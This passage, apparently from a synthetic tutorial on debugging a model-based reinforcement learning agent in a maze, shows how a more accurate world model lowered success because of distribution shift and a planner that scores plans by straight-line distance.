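| Error on the fixed test set | 0.30 | 0.12 |
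| Error on the training buffer | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Error on its own evaluation trajectories | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Ratio of evaluation loss to buffer loss | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Success rate | 70% | 40% |

The new model has a low loss on the fixed test set, but the agent's return is also low, so the next test is to measure the loss on the agent's own trajectories. That loss is high, averaging 0.45. It is 1.5 in the left-hand corridor, where the agent spends a quarter of its steps, and 0.1 everywhere else. The fixed test set had hardly any steps from that corridor.

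The team adds 5,000 steps from the corridor to the training data and retrains the model. As a control, it retrains another copy with 5,000 extra steps from the rest of the maze. With the corridor data, the error on the agent's own trajectories falls to 0.12 and success rises to 55%, while the control stays at 41%. Missing coverage therefore caused part of the gap, but the new model's success rate is still 15 points below the old one's, even though its loss is now low wherever the team measures it.

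The team takes 100 states from failed episodes, runs all the candidate plans in the simulator, and lets the planner choose by their real outcomes. It picks a plan that leads toward the goal in 24 states, compared with 22 when it uses the model's predictions, so better predictions would hardly help. The planner scores plans by their straight-line distance to the marker, and the corridor ends right behind a wall next to the marker. With a more accurate model, the planner reaches that dead end more reliably, which would explain why the agent does worse than it did with the old model. The team should measure distance along the corridors instead and run the agent again.
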